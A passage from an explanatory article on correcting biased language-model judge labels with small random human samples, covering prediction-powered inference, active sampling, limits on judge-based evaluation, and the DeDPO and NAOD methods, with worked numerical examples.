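The first part is tiny because there are so many model labels. The second part is smaller than it would be with human labels alone, because the model is right on most pairs and its errors vary less (0.148) than the passengers' answers do (0.245).

### Ignoring a useless model

If the model had tossed a coin for each pair, its errors would have varied more than the passengers' answers, and the correction would have made the estimate worse. The 400 human labels would have been worth only about 194. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a setting, λ, that controls how much the model counts:

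corrected share = people's share + λ × (model's share on the large set − model's share on the human-labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The program estimates the best value from the data, based on how closely the model's labels match people's. If the model labels at random, the best value is close to 0. In the company's case it is about 0.68, and the estimate is then about as precise as one from 744 human labels alone, though the company collected only 400.

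This version also shows how the model's choices adjust the passengers' result. Suppose the passengers picked A in 59% of their 400 pairs, and the model picked A in 64% of those same pairs and 62% of the large set. The 400 pairs apparently favored A slightly more than the large set does, so the program lowers the passengers' 59% by 0.68 × 2 points, to 57.6%.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a study. Adding model labels reduces the number of human labels needed by a proportion of about R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's labels account for. Here R² is 0.48, so with plenty of model labels, about 208 human labels would be enough where 400 would otherwise be needed.

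### Why the human sample has to be random

On a random sample, the model's expected error equals its average error over all the pairs, so subtracting the error measured on the sample removes the bias, whatever causes it. If the passengers had labelled only easy pairs, on which the model was one point too favourable to A, the company would have arrived at 61%. The human answers that RLTHF collects would also be unsuitable, because it picks the pairs whose labels look wrong instead of sampling at random.

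The model must also make its predictions independently of the human labels, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. If engineers adjusted the model's prompt until it agreed with the 400 passengers, its error would be smaller on those pairs than on the others. Under these conditions, a bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Asking more often where the model is unsure

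Random doesn't have to mean uniform. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the program request human labels more often for some pairs than for others, provided that it knows each pair's chance of selection. It starts from the model's label for every pair. Where a person also labels the pair, it adds a correction:

correction = (person's label − model's label) / chance of requesting the label

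Suppose the model is 95% sure of its labels on 5,000 pairs and 75% sure on another 5,000, and that these figures are accurate. The program requests about 133 human labels from the first group and 267 from the second, so each pair has a 2.7% chance of being checked in the first group and a 5.3% chance in the second. It should find about 7 disagreements in the first group and 67 in the second. Dividing these counts by the chances, which means multiplying them by 37.5 and 18.75, gives about 250 and 1,250, the true numbers of disagreements in the two groups. Requesting more labels for the doubtful pairs therefore doesn't distort the estimate.

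The best rule makes each pair's chance of getting a human label proportional to the typical size of the model's error on that pair. When labels are either right or wrong, this size is the square root of the probability that the model is wrong. In the example, following the model's uncertainty more closely is no better.

| How the program requests 400 labels | From the 95% group | From the 75% group | Labels needed to match 400 uniform requests |
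|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| In proportion to the chance of an error | 67 | 333 | 400 |
| Halfway between the two | 133 | 267 | 350 |

Sampling strictly in proportion gains nothing, because the few answers from the first group are weighted so heavily that the estimate becomes unstable. Zrnic and Candès mix their uncertainty rule with uniform sampling, mainly to guard against a worse case of the same problem. If the model's confidence on a pair were wrongly close to 100% and the program gave that pair a 1-in-1,000 chance of being sampled, one disagreement would count as 1,000 and move the estimate by ten points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also warns that a model's uncertainty is hard to measure and that extreme sampling chances inflate the variance.

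Every pair has some chance of being labeled by a person, so the language model's confident mistakes that RLTHF can miss may make this estimate less precise, but they don't bias it.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, estimating how many people approved of each candidate's messaging after the vote. A conventional machine-learning program, trained on half of the respondents, predicted the others' answers from details such as age, education and party. For Joe Biden's messaging, active sampling needed over 85% fewer answers than an ordinary survey of the same precision, and about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference with uniform sampling. These figures imply that the correction alone would have reduced the number of answers needed by about 80%, so it accounts for most of the reduction. Background details such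 as party presumably predict this opinion very well.

When the program had learned from only ten people, its uncertainty was a poor guide to which answers to collect, and active sampling could do worse than uniform sampling. Retraining after every 100 new answers fixed this, and active sampling then needed about 30% fewer answers than uniform sampling for Joe Biden and 35% fewer for Donald Trump.

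### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Language models often judge chatbots that are as capable as they are, and there the savings are much smaller. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study a chatbot whose answers each have a true score of 1 or 0, such as right or wrong. A judge model supplies a cheap guess at each score. If ρ is the correlation between the guesses and the true scores, then however many guesses there are,

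largest possible value of one true label = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the rail example, ρ² is the same 0.48 as before, so the 400 human labels can never be worth more than about 770.

Their main result assumes that the judge's guesses are right at least half the time, but no more often than the chatbot's answers. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge is at best equivalent to doubling the number of true labels. The proof covers every unbiased estimate that uses a uniform random sample of true labels and doesn't also model how the scores depend on the prompt.

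To see where the two comes from, suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge is also right about 90 of the answers. The most useful judge of this kind flags all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. The company then knows that half of the 20 flagged answers are wrong, but not which half. The formula then gives 1.8. If the chatbot and the judge were both right 99% of the time, the value would be 1.98, because half of the flags would still be false.

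A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a judge that flags 10% of them at random will match the true scores 82% of the time and estimate the error rate correctly on average. But its guesses will be useless for the correction because they are uncorrelated with the true scores.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings in human labels on two public benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbots in place of experts, the savings came close to a factor of two in some cases but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no guesses helped somewhat. Newer models are better judges, but the chatbots they judge are also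 better, and the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the chatbot.

The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, a true label used with the judge could be worth up to four without it. The factor of two also doesn't strictly apply to many preference comparisons, because when two systems are evenly matched, each wins about half the time, and a useful judge agrees with people more often than that. But if the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, ρ² is (1 − 2e)², where *e* is its error rate, so the judge has to agree with people more than 85% of the time to beat a factor of two.

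CoAct's theorem used the same expression but had no such limit. At a 25% error rate, it added the equivalent of 750 clean labels to the oracle's 300. With prediction-powered inference, the gain could be at most 100 labels when the two options are equally likely to be preferred, because the method has to use the true labels to estimate the bias in the errors.

### From an average to a reward model

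Correcting the average leaves the individual labels unchanged. Suppose the language model overestimates the preference for A by ten percentage points when A is a night train, which is true of half the pairs, and is accurate on the rest. Subtracting five points gives the right overall share preferring A, but a reward model trained on the original labels would still overrate night trains.

*PPI++* applies the correction to the training objective instead. For any candidate reward function, the loss measures how badly it fits a set of labels, and the program minimises

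corrected loss = loss on human labels + λ × (loss on model labels, large set − loss on model labels, human-labelled pairs)

The part in brackets averages to zero for every candidate, because both of its terms measure the fit to the same model's labels on pairs from the same source. The corrected loss therefore has the same expected value as the loss on human labels alone. The method covers logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features. A program could use the method to learn how much weight passengers give to price and to changing trains.

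Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, bring the correction into direct preference optimization for image generators. A human label now does two jobs. It teaches the generator about one pair of images, and it offsets the model's likely mistakes on similar pairs. Suppose a vision-language model wrongly picks the first image in four similar pairs, and a person labels one of them. With a label of 1 for the first image and 0 for the second, the method sets the labelled pair's target to

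1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3

The 4 is the total number of pairs divided by the number with human labels. The other three pairs keep their wrong label of 1, so the four targets average 0, which is correct. If people labelled only one pair in 25, the labelled pair's target would be −24, and a single mistake by a labeller would do much more harm.

The team trained two image generators, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL, on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. People had labelled a quarter of the pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled the rest. The table shows the average PickScore, an automatic rating from a network trained on human choices between images.

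| Labels used for training | FiFA, SD1.5 | FiFA, SDXL | HPDv2, SD1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 model, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 model, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

The correction helped in three of the four cases and brought the scores close to those from 5,000 human labels. But on HPDv2, the four kinds of training gave nearly the same results, so that dataset provides little evidence about any of them.

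Pham and colleagues also tested much worse labels by replacing Qwen, which agreed with people on just over 80% of pairs, with CLIP, an older model that agreed on only about 50%. Labels that poor contain almost no information, so a correction can at best match the score from human labels alone. With SDXL on FiFA, the corrected score was 22.57, the same as from human labels alone. With SD1.5, it was 21.90, nearly as high as with Qwen's labels and well above the 21.76 from human labels alone. Some of SD1.5's improvement must therefore have come from something other than the information in the model labels.

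The corrected training was also stable. With the human labels fixed at about 1,200, the uncorrected method's score on SD1.5 peaked at 8,000 model labels and was lower at 98,000, while the corrected method's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The extra model labels didn't hurt the corrected method, but they helped it little, much as the limit on averages would suggest.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people, judged the finished images. On 200 prompts, it preferred the corrected SDXL to the version trained on 5,000 human labels about 57% of the time, and the reverse roughly 30% of the time. The correction aims to reproduce training on human labels, so it can't explain this result. Gemini's own preferences may have contributed.

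### Choosing comparisons that separate taste from bias

In these tests, people labelled an arbitrary quarter of the data. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead choose which comparisons a judge should label, and show that this choice can expose a hidden bias. Suppose a judge is ten points too favourable to long answers on technical questions and ten points too unfavourable to them in casual chat. The errors cancel if the two kinds of comparison are equally common. But if an active learner fills 80% of its batch with technical questions, the judge's labels for that batch will be, on average, six points too favourable to long answers.

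Their method, NAOD, fits people's preferences and the judge's bias together:

judge's reward gap = people's reward gap + judge's bias on this pair

Like the reward, the bias is a weighted sum of features, and a label from the judge may reflect either one. Suppose people may value detail and the judge may favour length. If the more detailed answer is also the longer one in all 100 pairs, we can't separate the two effects using the judge's labels, so those labels provide no information about how much people value detail. The table shows what happens when some of the more detailed answers are shorter, assuming each label carries about the same information.

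| Pairs in which the detailed answer is longer | Pairs in which it is shorter | Labels' worth of information about people's preference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |

A rule that ignored the bias would value all three batches at 100. NAOD uses the last column and gives more weight to preferences that would change which response a chatbot chooses.

Du and colleagues tested NAOD on stored votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, with 17 language models as judges. Each run used 32 to 512 human labels and selected 256 to 1,024 comparisons for the judge. Every rule for selecting these comparisons used the same final fitting step, which accounted for the judge's bias. *Regret* here is how far the resulting choice of responses fell short of the choice under a reward function fitted to other human votes.

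| How the program chose comparisons | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same rule as NAOD, ignoring the judge's bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD reduced regret by 29% compared with the version that ignored the bias, but it predicted human choices only 0.06 percentage points better. The regret also depends on an estimated reference. Before any of these runs, the program had learned the pattern of the judges' biases from 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels, which don't count towards the budgets. A company with that many human labels would already have far more than the 512 it was trying to limit itself to, although it could reuse them for later projects.

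Allowing for bias can make results worse when there is too little of this earlier data. In a simulation with 960 judge labels, NAOD with few past examples did worse than the rule that ignored bias. It matched that rule with about 960 past examples and did better with twice as many.

The joint model avoids the ceiling on averages, because judge labels keep adding information as long as some pairs separate people's taste from the judge's bias. But it assumes that we know which features the bias depends on. If the judge also favoured a confident tone and the program had no feature for tone, the program could attribute that bias to people's preferences. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require us to know what causes the bias.

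### Whose preferences the correction recovers

All of these methods correct towards the preferences of the people who supplied the human labels. If the company had recruited its 400 labellers from business travellers, it would have replaced the language model's bias with those travellers' preferences. Du and colleagues define their target as the average preferences of a human population, which in their tests means the people who voted on Chatbot Arena.

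Even a perfect sample of passengers wouldn't correct the model towards any individual passenger's preferences. If Ruth is among the 43% who prefer B, a program trained on the corrected labels would still choose the wrong journey for her.

Correcting the model to reflect Ruth's preferences would require her own answers on pairs drawn at random from the journeys she might make. Even if the model's labels matched her choices as closely as they matched the passengers', combining them with her ten answers would give an estimate at most as precise as one from 19 answers without the model. The margin of error would be about 22 points either way, too wide to detect a lean of five points.
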